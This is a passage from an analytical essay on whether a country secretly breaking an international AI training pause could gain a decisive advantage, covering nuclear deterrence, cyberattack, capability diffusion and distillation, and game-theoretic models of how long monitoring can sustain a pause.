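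The argument depends on larger savings than Pimpale's evidence supports. A tenfold reduction would cut the interceptor's cost from $10 million to $1 million, the same as the missile's, but reaching $100,000 would take a hundredfold reduction. Equal costs might still be enough if the first strike had destroyed most of the missiles.

Pimpale also gives figures from two space launch companies, where the direct cost of what they sell, including materials and manufacturing, is 31 to 51 percent of spending. If AI eliminated every other expense, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. The savings could be larger, because some of the direct cost is engineers' time and military suppliers have extra paperwork that AI could take over. But a tenfold cut would still require eliminating most of the direct cost.

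A country also couldn't hide a programme on this scale, because others would see thousands of new satellites and interceptors in orbit. They would probably have years to respond. Winter-Levy describes a more worrying case for a pledge, in which better software gets more out of data a country already collects. The other country would see nothing new and might not know its launchers had become easier to find.

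Such a hidden advantage has a precedent. Winter-Levy says that between the 1960s and the 1980s the American navy was at times much better at tracking Soviet submarines than most people realise, partly because Moscow was slow to make them quieter. But its tracking was never good enough for a "splendid" first strike, one that would have left the Soviets unable to retaliate.

AI could reopen a gap like that faster than a defender can close it. In *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI speeds up research on undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. The field would then make a century's progress by 2040, before the last of the twelve planned Columbia-class submarines was first deployed. They write that the first submarine of that class will take about 11 years to build.

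A country that couldn't redesign its submarines in time could still move them. Fearon relays a suggestion that the United States could keep some in Lake Superior and China could keep some in Lake Qinghai, where enemy navies couldn't reach them.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that a very fast takeoff could change their conclusion. They think this depends on whether AI turns into military advantage faster than the threatened state adapts. Even in a very fast takeoff, they expect testing, military doctrine and political caution to slow the attacker.

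### Cyberattack

Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command. A cyberattack needs no factories, and the attacker could prepare it in secret. Mythos Preview and the attack on Hugging Face have already shown that AI can hack well.

Those cases involved commercial software and services on the internet. Nuclear networks use several separate channels, some of which may not be digital, and an attacker can't practise on them without appearing to start a war. An intruder also has to stay hidden, perhaps for years. Even Pimpale thinks AI is unlikely to be able to hack launch-on-warning systems outright, though it might confuse or delay them.

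Delay alone could help a wider attack. But Fearon points out that a country can repair its communications, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the repairs were finished. Some countries have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country.

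The same skills might make war slightly less likely if both sides had them, because a general who suspects that the enemy has hacked the army's computers will trust complex plans less. A one-sided advantage is more dangerous. Fearon thinks that a country able to clear intruders from its own networks while disabling its rival's could gain a great deal in a conventional war.

### New weapons and faster growth

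A secret AI lead in conventional weapons could seriously harm the cheated state without letting its rival dominate it. Fearon notes that drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan, but he doubts such weapons would let one nuclear power conquer another. They also have to work against an enemy trying to counter them, and systems that do well in controlled settings often fail in those conditions, according to *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*.

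Nobody can rule out that a secret AI lead could produce a weapon no one has yet imagined. Fearon answers that if AI can do anything the laws of physics allow, no policy offers protection and there is little left to discuss. He grants that reliable mind control would overturn his argument if only one side had it.

Forethought, a research organisation, considers a peaceful route, in which the leader in AI outgrows everyone else. In its model, a larger economy also grows faster. Output after time t is Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is the starting output and k is a constant. If one bloc starts with 60 percent of world output and a rival has the other 40 percent, the leading bloc's share rises to 86 percent by the time world output has grown sevenfold, and to 98 percent by the time it has grown 61-fold.

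For its lead to be decisive, a country first needs more than half of world output, because otherwise the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought thinks AI could raise that share to about 70 percent if it did for America what the industrial revolution did for Britain. The leader would also have to keep its technology from spreading. Everyone would notice a boom on this scale, but they might not know that a broken pledge was behind it.

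The cheated state might notice its rival's boom too late. In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) simulates two competing economies thousands of times. An early lead fades in some runs but compounds in others, even without self-improving AI, because the leader learns from using its systems and reinvests the profits. Acting helps a follower far more while the gap is small. If the lead comes from an intelligence explosion, little the follower does after the explosion starts makes much difference.

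Even a country with an enormous economy has trouble coercing a nuclear power. Winter-Levy says the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output but little ability to change what the North Korean government does on issues it cares about.

### The atomic monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. It did not use this monopoly to attack the Soviet Union or dictate terms to it, and in 1948 Stalin felt free to blockade West Berlin. Winter-Levy attributes American restraint to political and moral limits. American leaders thought the public would not accept an unprovoked nuclear attack, and they did not want to start another war.

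The United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to disarm the Soviet Union, but that precedent is only limited reassurance for a state that fears being cheated. America's early bombs were few and had to travel by aircraft, so it had no easy and certain way to disarm its rival. Its restraint was also a choice, which another government might not make. On the other hand, the United States and China both have nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and the Soviet Union then had none.

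The US nuclear monopoly was also public, and its end was easier to detect than an AI breakthrough would be. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes how British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive particles from the Soviet test on paper filters. Some senior officials in Washington refused to believe the Soviets had tested a bomb until they saw more evidence. A new AI model produces no fallout, so a complying state would probably take longer to notice one, and longer still to accept what it meant.

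### The trouble with using a secret lead

A secret lead cannot frighten a rival that doesn't know about it, just as the Soviet Dead Hand could not deter anyone while it was secret. To demand concessions, a cheater has to prove what it can do, and the proof may undo the advantage. If it shows that it can track the rival's launchers, the rival will move them, and if it shows that it can enter a network, the rival will look for the flaw. The proof also reveals that the cheater broke the pledge.

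Secrecy is therefore more useful for a surprise attack than for blackmail. It also helps a cheater that is willing to wait until its lead is so large that revealing it does no harm. A surprise attack requires leaders who would risk their own cities on an untested plan, and waiting requires keeping the secret for a long time. Pimpale expects a country that could win a nuclear war to have enormous leverage without fighting one, but it gains that leverage only once its rivals believe it could win.

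Even a publicly known AI lead might not win a crisis. Fearon compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the side willing to accept more risk wins. A weaker state fighting for its survival may accept more risk than a stronger one with less at stake.

### What the cheated state could do

The cheated state can make its nuclear forces harder to find, and many ways to do this are cheap and need no advanced AI. Such precautions can also make accidents more likely. Trucks carrying nuclear missiles crash more often if they drive faster, and a government that fears for its command network may give junior officers authority to launch.

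A more aggressive response is to wreck the rival's project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a deterrence system they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Any state that sought sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage it, first with cyberattacks and, if those failed, by bombing data centres, so neither side would try. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects to great powers threatening to attack each other over AI, and recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead.

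MAIM gives much less protection against secret cheating than against an open race, because a state can't sabotage a project it hasn't found. If the state has a 50 percent chance of finding the project in time, and sabotage then works 80 percent of the time, the cheater still succeeds 60 percent of the time. Pimpale adds that sabotage works only early on, before the rival has trained the systems that matter. A state afraid of waiting too long might also attack a rival that has kept its word.

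In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) suggest a less dangerous course for the United States, which is to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it. This would help a state under a pledge because it raises S even if the state never discovers the cheating.

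### Promising not to use the advantage

Patell and Guest worry that other countries might start a war to stop the United States from gaining a decisive advantage, even if no such advantage is technically possible. They therefore ask how the United States, as the leader, could convince rivals that it would not engage in "trampling", their term for using powerful AI to threaten rivals' survival.

Such a promise is hard to believe because the gains from breaking it could far exceed any penalty that seems heavy today, and because the people in power, or their intentions, could change once domination became possible. Spending money to show good faith doesn't help much, since an aggressive government would willingly spend as much to avoid being attacked before it was ready. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about placing assets in escrow, which the United States would lose if it broke its word,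 although the assets might have to be enormous.

The United States could also try to make trampling impossible, for instance with AI systems that refuse to help with it. But developers can't yet make refusals fully reliable, and this guarantee couldn't rule out secret cheating, because a rival would have to be sure there were no other systems it didn't know about. A state already caught breaking a training restraint would also find it much harder to convince anyone that it would keep a new promise.

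Patell and Guest are more hopeful when the rival is unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, or whether it would use one to trample others. If a government puts those chances at 30, 50 and 40 percent, each assuming the ones before it, the implied chance that it will be trampled is 6 percent. Reassurance that cuts the last figure to 20 percent would cut the total to 3 percent, which may be enough to prevent a war.

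### Evidence that would change the estimate

On the evidence so far, a secret AI lead seems unlikely to be decisive against a country with well-hidden nuclear weapons. The risk is higher for a country whose nuclear force is small or easy to track, and it would rise for every country if research by AI kept accelerating for a year or more with little extra computing power. There would also be more reason to worry if AI followed quiet submarines for weeks in an exercise, if it entered an isolated military network in a test, or if satellites and interceptors saw a real tenfold fall in price.

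A secret AI lead is less likely to be decisive if each advance in AI takes more effort than the last, if defenders repair software faster than attackers can exploit it, or if armed forces still need many years to turn better models into working weapons. The same is true if AI-assisted searches keep failing against cheap decoys.

Governments would keep many of these results secret, but their purchases may offer a clue. A navy that learned its submarines were easy to track would have a strong reason to stop ordering more of the same kind and spend the money on other ways to retaliate. The clue would come late, because large shipbuilding programmes change slowly, and it would not reveal weaknesses the navy had not discovered.

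## How fast a cheater's gains would spread to its rival

A lead well short of domination can still hurt a complying state, but it hurts less if it doesn't last. AI companies seldom stay ahead for long, because rivals read their papers, hire their staff and imitate their products. If a cheater's gains spread to the complying state in the same way, the cheater's advantage and the complying state's loss would both be limited.

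In the RAND model, diffusion of the cheater's gains to its rival raises B, the amount that goes to the country finishing second. With A at 10, x at 0.3 and c at 1, raising B from 2 to 6 halves exposure, from 1.6 to 0.8. Temptation falls from 0.6 to −0.2 because the other side will soon share the prize. Fast enough diffusion would therefore turn this prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

### How far behind the followers are

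Researchers usually express the gap in time, by finding when the leader first matched the follower's best score. Epoch AI, a research organisation, does this with an index that combines many benchmarks. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, estimates each model's ability from which questions it gets right. CAISI (2026) applied this method to DeepSeek V4 Pro, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) applied it to a model from another Chinese company.

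Other studies compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones, which stay on their owners' servers. UK AISI, CAISI's British counterpart, compared them on hacking, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared them on the length of the tasks they can finish. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the latest figures. It counts the days between an open-weight release and the first public closed model with the same score.

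| Measured by | Comparison | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models | 2023 to late 2025 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | May 2026 | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models | July 2026 | About 6 months |
| UK AISI | Open-weight and closed models, hacking only | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
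| Mozilla | Open-weight and closed models, length of task | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | December 3, 2026 | 93 days |

The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so the two kinds of comparison measure nearly the same thing. McGuire's May 2026 estimate of eight months matches CAISI's from the same month. The shortest lag in the table, 64 days, may overstate how long Moonshot took to catch up. It runs from the release of Claude Fable 5.1 to the day Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Fable. But Moonshot had released the model itself on October 23, according to The Next Web, which makes the lag 52 days.

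Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro is about two months behind. CAISI, which chose its benchmarks in advance and included some that are not public, found a lag of eight months. *How far behind are open models?* finds the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with a lag of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because companies can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident.

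The lag also varies by skill. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind at launch by Raschka's measure. But it scored 32.2 percent on hacking, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, a news report on UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro did far better on a hacking test than its predecessor, so that gap may have narrowed within months. But Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 is still six to seven months behind on hacking, according to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

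A lag in months is a poor measure of how much better the leading model is. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded that the gap between the top American and Chinese models had "closed almost completely", and Caixin Global (2026) gives the report's figure as 2.7 percent. On CAISI's scale, however, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 in the spring of 2026 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 percent of the tasks that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving. That difference is large for an agent that has to complete many steps in a row.

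For released models, a lag of three to eight months seems a fair estimate. According to Mozilla's figures, the length of task that open-weight models can finish doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models, so the lag could shrink further. It would disappear in under a year if both trends continued, but that seems doubtful because a follower has less left to imitate as it gets closer.

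### How one model learns from another

One way to catch up is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A company without access to the stronger model's weights can do it in four steps:

1. It writes or collects a large set of questions that cover the skills it wants, such as programming or using a web browser.
2. It sends them to the stronger model through ordinary paid accounts and saves the answers.
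3. It throws out bad answers, for instance by running the code or checking the result of a calculation.
4. It trains its own model to make the remaining answers more probable, word by word.

The company can also use the stronger model to grade the weaker model's attempts, then train the weaker model on those grades.

Collecting a million answers of 5,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one) would cost $22,500 at the $4.50 per million tokens that CAISI lists for GPT-5.4 mini. Even at ten times that price, the total would be tiny beside the cost of training a leading model from scratch.

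Distillation works best when the answer shows how the model reached it and a computer can check the result, as in mathematics and short programs. It is less effective for long tasks that require a model to detect and recover from its own mistakes, because the saved answers cover only the situations the stronger model encountered. Many companies also hide most of their models' reasoning, so the copier gets the conclusions but few of the steps behind them. Imitation alone also won't make the copier's model better than the one it imitates.

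CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this description. On one set of mathematics problems, it scored 98.6 percent, close to the 99.5 percent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 41.7 percent and Mythos Preview scored 80.1 percent. But a company that trained its model with well-known benchmarks in mind would get much the same pattern, so these scores are not evidence that Z.ai copied anyone.

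American companies and former officials say Chinese labs rely on distillation. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that large and small Chinese labs use it to "freeload" on American research and make up for their shortage of chips. Chhabra is head of national security at Anthropic, which competes with these labs. McGuire accuses Beijing of "distillation attacks" as part of a campaign to steal American technology, but gives no figures for their scale or how much of China's progress they explain.

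Distillation seems to explain only part of how Chinese labs have kept close. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* credits DeepSeek with several new techniques that made its models much cheaper to train and run. Anthropic's restrictions also offer a rough test. In September 2025, according to Chhabra, the company barred firms anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by Chinese entities from using Claude. If access to Claude had kept Chinese labs close, they should then have fallen further behind. But UK AISI found that their lag in hacking had narrowed, from 6–10 months in its earlier tests to 4–7 months. The labs either did not depend much on Claude, found other models to learn from, or got around the ban.

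### What secrecy holds back

The best-known case of fast diffusion began with a public release. In September 2024, OpenAI launched o1, a model trained to reason step by step, and showed that its results improved when it had more time to think. Other developers then knew that the approach worked and had a product to test. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well. According to Rhodium Group, DeepSeek published R1's weights and details of its training, so developers everywhere could copy the method and build on the model.

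A state that secretly broke a training restraint would not release its model's weights or let outsiders query the model, so its rival could neither download the model nor distil it. The measured lags run from one public release to another, so they are a poor guide to how fast gains from secret cheating would spread. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

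Mythos Preview, which Anthropic first offered only to selected organisations, shows how much a company can hold back. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, CAISI gives it 57 percent, against 41 for GPT-5.5 and 21 for GLM-5.2. An observer who could test only GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 would have put the Chinese model 20 points behind, when the true gap was 36. (GPT-5.5 did slightly better than Mythos Preview on CAISI's other hacking test.)

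Theft is the most powerful of the channels that would stay open, since a spy who takes the weights gets the whole model, not just an imitation. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a single portable drive. Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project sent home enough detail for the first Soviet bomb to be close to a copy of an American one, although the Soviet Union still took until 1949 to build it. But a state can hardly count on theft, because it needs a source inside the secret programme, and the cheater will guard a programme that breaks a treaty more closely than a commercial one. If the theft succeeds, it also reveals the cheating, so the complying state can stop complying while it catches up.

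People also spread knowledge by defecting or changing jobs. They may bring methods rather than weights, and methods are slower to put to use but harder to secure. If AI systems took over much of the research, less knowledge would spread this way or through leaks and spying.

Researchers in the two countries also start from the same published work, so the complying side may discover the cheater's methods for itself. A training restraint makes this harder, because some ideas show their value only in large training runs that the complying state has promised not to do. The complying state also wouldn't know that the cheater's approach worked. DeepSeek knew this about o1, and such knowledge saves a rival from spending months on approaches that don't work.

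A halt in publishing can alert a rival to secret research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. A sudden halt in AI publishing would stand out less, because AI companies already keep many of their methods private.

### Why diffusion doesn't help both sides equally

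Suppose China is eight months behind when the two countries agree to stop at the current American level, and it secretly continues. At first diffusion helps China, because it can imitate the American models already on sale, which is easier now that the American level is fixed. Once China passes that level, it has nobody left to copy and will probably slow down. The United States is then behind, but it doesn't know there is anything to copy.

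If the United States cheats instead, China loses access to the new American models it has been following. The American models on sale stay at the agreed level while the secret ones improve. Chinese officials would see their own companies catch up with every American model they could test, and might conclude that the pledge was working.

A complying state can also do less with what it learns. Distillation is a form of training, so a state that used a rival's outputs to build a model above the agreed limit would also break the pledge. It could still buy or download a better model and run it, and until it discovers the breach, this is most of the protection that diffusion can give it.

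Copying a model also doesn't provide the chips needed to run it. Chhabra told the Senate that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that companies probably made about 100 times as many of them. Multiplying those figures puts Chinese output at about a quarter of one percent of the American total, well below the 2 percent that McGuire expects for 2026. Chhabra and McGuire may be counting different things in different years. Chinese companies also have more computing power than either figure implies, because they buy American chips, smuggle them through third countries and rent them over the internet, as McGuire points out.

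If China stole a model that the United States had secretly trained, and could run it only on Chinese chips, McGuire's figure implies that China could run one copy for every 50 that American agencies used to find software flaws or design experiments. The United States would not face this limit with a model copied from China, so the spread of software protects it better than it protects China. For new weapons, factories may matter more than chips. According to Chhabra, China's manufacturing and defence industries are more than twice as large as America's, and its shipbuilding capacity is more than 200 times as large, so a copied design for a drone or a ship could be worth more to China than to the country that invented it.

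### Selling the gains or hoarding them

A company that trains past the limit to win customers has to let them use the model. Rivals can then query it, distil it and look for signs of how it works. The release might also expose the cheating, although the company could claim it had found a more efficient way to train within the limit. The victim would lag by roughly the time the cheater kept the model to itself, plus the few months copying takes.

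An army or intelligence agency has no customers, so it can keep a hacking model on closed networks and use it sparingly. The victim may see the damage without learning what caused it. Chhabra says China's policy of military-civil fusion channels commercial AI into military and intelligence work. This spreads capability from companies to the army, but does not bring the army's models into the open.

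A company could also do both, selling models at the agreed level while using better ones internally to speed up its research. Its public releases would look normal while the gap between what it sold and what it had kept growing. In the RAND example, a cheater that keeps its gains to itself moves B back from 6 towards 2. At 2, exposure is back to 1.6 and a state again gains by cheating on a complying rival.

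A hidden model earns no revenue and gets no feedback from customers, so a private company would struggle to keep one hidden for long without government money. A state that wanted one particular military advantage might accept those losses.

Diffusion limits the loss best when the cheater can profit only by selling. For example, a company that skips the tests a pledge requires so that it can launch early gains some weeks of sales, but competitors can study its model from the first day. A commercial breach of a training restraint is similar, except that the victim may have to abandon its own pledge before it can make full use of what it learns. If the cheater is an intelligence service with a private hacking model, or a lab whose hidden models do its research, diffusion gives little protection unless someone steals the model or defects. Even then, a victim short of chips might not be able to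 run enough copies to catch up.

When the cheater's gain is a dangerous ability, its spread can make matters worse. CAISI warns that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards. If a cheater released such a model with a new ability to attack power grids, the complying government and any criminal group with enough computers to run the model could download it the same day.

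## How long a paused country is exposed to secret training

A complying state risks more under a pledge to restrain training than under the other candidate pledges. It can seldom copy what its rival trains in secret, so its main protection is to resume training before the rival catches up or pulls ahead.

### What a pause or a cap would forbid

A pause would stop both countries from training more capable models, but they could keep using existing ones and doing safety research. A cap would allow training up to some limit, which negotiators could set on the size of a training run, the abilities of the finished model, or the computing power a company uses for research.

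*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft agreement that would limit the size of training runs. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. The draft measures training in FLOP, the number of calculations a run performs. Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, those between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The Chinese company DeepSeek had already exceeded the upper limit by early 2025 with R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, because better algorithms would let developers do more with each calculation.

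In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Dean and Larsen instead propose limiting the share of its computing power that a company spends on making models more capable, in their example by cutting it from 66 to 20 percent. Companies would log every job their chips run, and Dean and Larsen think auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to deceive them. If that means 6 percent of all the company's computing power, a company limited to 20 percent could use 26 percent undetected, which is a small breach compared with a secret data centre.

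### How long a follower takes to pass a leader that stops

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how long a complying state would have to respond. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion from the leader. If the leader stops, the gap G shrinks each month by

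a + δG,

where a is the progress from the follower's own research and δ is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month. Diffusion therefore fades as the gap closes, and the follower's own research has to do the rest.

The gap reaches zero after

ln(1 + u) / δ months,

where u is δG₀/a, the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops, and G₀ is the gap at that moment. Suppose diffusion closes about 13 percent of the gap each month and u is 3.9, so that diffusion supplies about 80 percent of the follower's progress. The follower then needs 12 months to catch up, although it is only six months behind. A follower that relied entirely on its own research, at a constant speed, would catch up in six.

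MIRI's estimate is closer to the second case. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They expect an agreement between only the United States and China to lose its effect in a couple of years, when the next closest developer would catch up.

The 12-month figure is a target taken from the AI Futures Project, not a result of Gan's model, and Gan chose the strength of diffusion to match it. The six-month lag is within the range researchers have measured, but nobody has measured how long a follower takes to pass a leader that has stopped.

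### Why the response window shrinks

Both countries' models stay the same during a pause, so the gap between them does too. But both countries keep installing chips to serve their customers. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, and that a country needs four times as much computing power to double the speed of its research. The speed at which a country could do research therefore doubles every year. A country that starts cheating later in the pause has the same gap to close but more chips, so it needs less time to catch up.

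The first two columns of the table show how fast this happens in Gan's main example. The last two show how much each country would give up to deter cheating, and what the agreement would be worth after subtracting that. If the two countries raced instead, each would get 1.0.

| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of the agreement after that cost |
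|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The response window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart. An inspection system that found every secret programme within ten months would be good enough on the first day of the pause. A year into the pause, it would find a new programme more than a month too late. A treaty that kept the same detection standard throughout the pause would therefore become less safe each month, even if everyone complied and the visible gap never changed.

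### What cheating would cost in Gan's example

Gan gives each country the same payoffs. Survival is worth 1 and full control over the technology is worth another 4, which the two countries split equally unless one breaks out. The chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent if neither trains, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Training costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. In the notation used here, and before any spending on monitoring, the payoffs are:

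- R = 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5
- T = 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2
- P = 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0
- S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

Temptation is 0.7, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. The complying state loses 1.9 in total, but its exposure, the part it could recover by racing too, is only 0.4. Racing would win back a share of control worth 1.2 after allowing for the chance of catastrophe, but the state would spend another 0.6 on training and lose 0.2 because the second programme makes survival less likely. The remaining 1.5 is the value of the pause itself.

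That 0.4 also makes the complying state's threat to restart training believable. If the chance of catastrophe when both countries train were above 53 percent instead of 40, exposure would be negative. The complying state would then do better to stay paused even after discovering the cheating, and a rival that knew this would have no reason to fear being caught.

Gan finds this problem when the game uses the higher risks from the rest of the model, in which a race ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. For the first six months the leader would not restart, so no amount of monitoring could deter the follower. Safety research then makes a race survivable enough for the threat of restarting to work, and the agreement is possible from month 6.1 to month 10.4. A very dangerous technology can leave the complying state with little to gain from racing and no way to punish a cheater.

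### Deterring a cheater without catching most cheaters

A cheater that the other side catches in time ends up in a race, with a payoff of 1.0 instead of 3.2. Getting caught costs it 2.2, about three times the 0.7 it hoped to gain. The chance of timely detection that makes cheating no better than complying is therefore

(T − R) / (T − P) = 0.7 / 2.2 = 32 percent.

This level of monitoring deters a rival whose payoffs match those Gan assumes, but it gives little protection to a state whose rival cheats anyway. The rival's leaders may think they are better than average at hiding a programme, or may value control more than Gan assumes. Since 68 percent of secret programmes would still succeed, the complying state's average payoff after a violation would be 0.73, and its total loss would fall only from 1.9 to 1.77.

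Catching 90 percent of cheaters would take about six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause. At Gan's prices, that would cost each country 5.2, more than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement. If both countries spent their entire gain on monitoring, they would catch slightly less than half of cheaters. A government that considers only whether inspections would deter its rival could therefore agree to a pause that leaves it badly protected if deterrence fails.

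### When the agreement stops being worth its cost

A shorter window requires more frequent checks, and each country will pay for them only while the agreement is worth more to it than a race. In the main example, this lasts until 18.9 months into the pause, when the time the follower would need to catch up falls below 6.9 months. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but neither country would want to pay for the inspections.

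The date when support for the agreement ends depends heavily on the assumptions. It is month 10.9 if either the leader needs two months to restart or computing power doubles every three months. The agreement never begins if monitoring costs twice as much, but at half the cost it lasts until month 31.8, too late for a new cheater to catch up before the planned 36-month pause ends. A verified promise by both sides to do equal safety research extends the agreement to month 25.5, because a safer pause is more worth keeping.

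A pause is harder to sustain between near equals. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader, and gains nothing from diffusion, catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it from training secretly takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than either country would accept in the main example. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could at least begin.

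If the two countries start exactly level, any secret progress puts the cheater ahead, so how long an agreement lasts depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. It lasts 12.4 months if a decisive lead requires the equivalent of a year's progress at full speed, but no agreement is possible if six months' progress is enough.

China's position falls between these cases. Gan's follower does as much research as the leader could do with 1.7 percent of its own computing power. That is close to McGuire's figure of 2 percent for Chinese chip production, but that figure leaves out foreign chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025. The United States may therefore have less than 12 months to respond, even if China is as far behind as Gan assumes.

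China would also need time to respond to American cheating. Gan assumes that China has 12 months to do so throughout the pause. If the American programme also gains from growing computing power and needs a year's worth of full-speed progress to win, China's time to respond shrinks faster than America's, and the agreement ends at month 12.4.

### Falling behind without losing

In Gan's game, the paused leader loses as soon as the follower passes it. The underlying model of AI development doesn't support this if winning means being the first to build AI that outperforms human experts in every field. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader suspects nothing for the whole 36 months, the follower moves ahead after a year. But the leader restarts on schedule and still builds that AI first, at month 39.6.

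The leader wins because its computing power has grown 64-fold during the pause, which makes its research eight times as fast. The follower has had nobody to copy since it took the lead, and its own research runs at about 13 percent of the leader's speed. The leader's losses then depend on what the follower can do with better models during the two years or more that it is ahead. The follower could break into a great many networks. But a secret lead seems unlikely to let one country disarm another that has well-hidden nuclear weapons, and if the follower can't disarm the leader, the leader could recover from a breach that Gan's game counts as a defeat.

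Gan describes the payoffs, monitoring costs and risks as illustrative, and says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, so the 18.9 months is not a forecast of how long a real treaty would last. The explanation for why the window shrinks is more convincing because it depends only on the cheater's usable computing power continuing to grow. Whether a real cheater could sustain that growth depends on how many chips it can hide.

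### How much computing power could a country hide?

The best-known proposal for a long restraint is Plan A, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in July 2026. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), the group's year-by-year scenario of the plan, is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030.

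Plan A keeps AI development going for several years under a shared ceiling. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing for the scenario, explains how the two countries would enforce it:

1. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, which only a few factories can make.
2. They trace existing chips through sales records and look for large data centres, which are hard to hide because they use so much electricity.
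3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can see what the other is doing.

Both countries then raise the ceiling together and publish their research. In the mid-2030s they pause when their AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts, and use those systems to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

The AI Futures Project expects this search to find 98.5 percent of existing chips. Alexander reports the group's calculation that a country using the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The group's forecasters see about a 10 percent chance that a hidden project would match top experts in every field before 2040 while remaining undetected, and about a 50 percent chance that the deal will collapse or badly weaken by then. An open collapse would return both countries to something near P, so on these estimates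 the complying state has more reason to fear that the agreement will collapse than that its rival will secretly break it.

The hidden project would take a decade, despite starting about a year short of superintelligence, because it has few chips. In one branch of the scenario, it has the equivalent of 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips, while the world has the equivalent of 200 million and uses about half of them for AI research. That gives the project one two-hundredth of the normal research capacity. Under Gan's rule that four times the computing power doubles the speed of research, the project would work about 14 times more slowly, so a year's progress would take 14 years.

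If a country hid more chips, say 1.5 percent of the world's total, the same arithmetic gives it 3 percent of the normal research capacity, and it would make the year's progress in less than six years. This is only a rough check on a much more detailed forecast, but it suggests that the decade of safety depends heavily on inspectors finding nearly all the chips.

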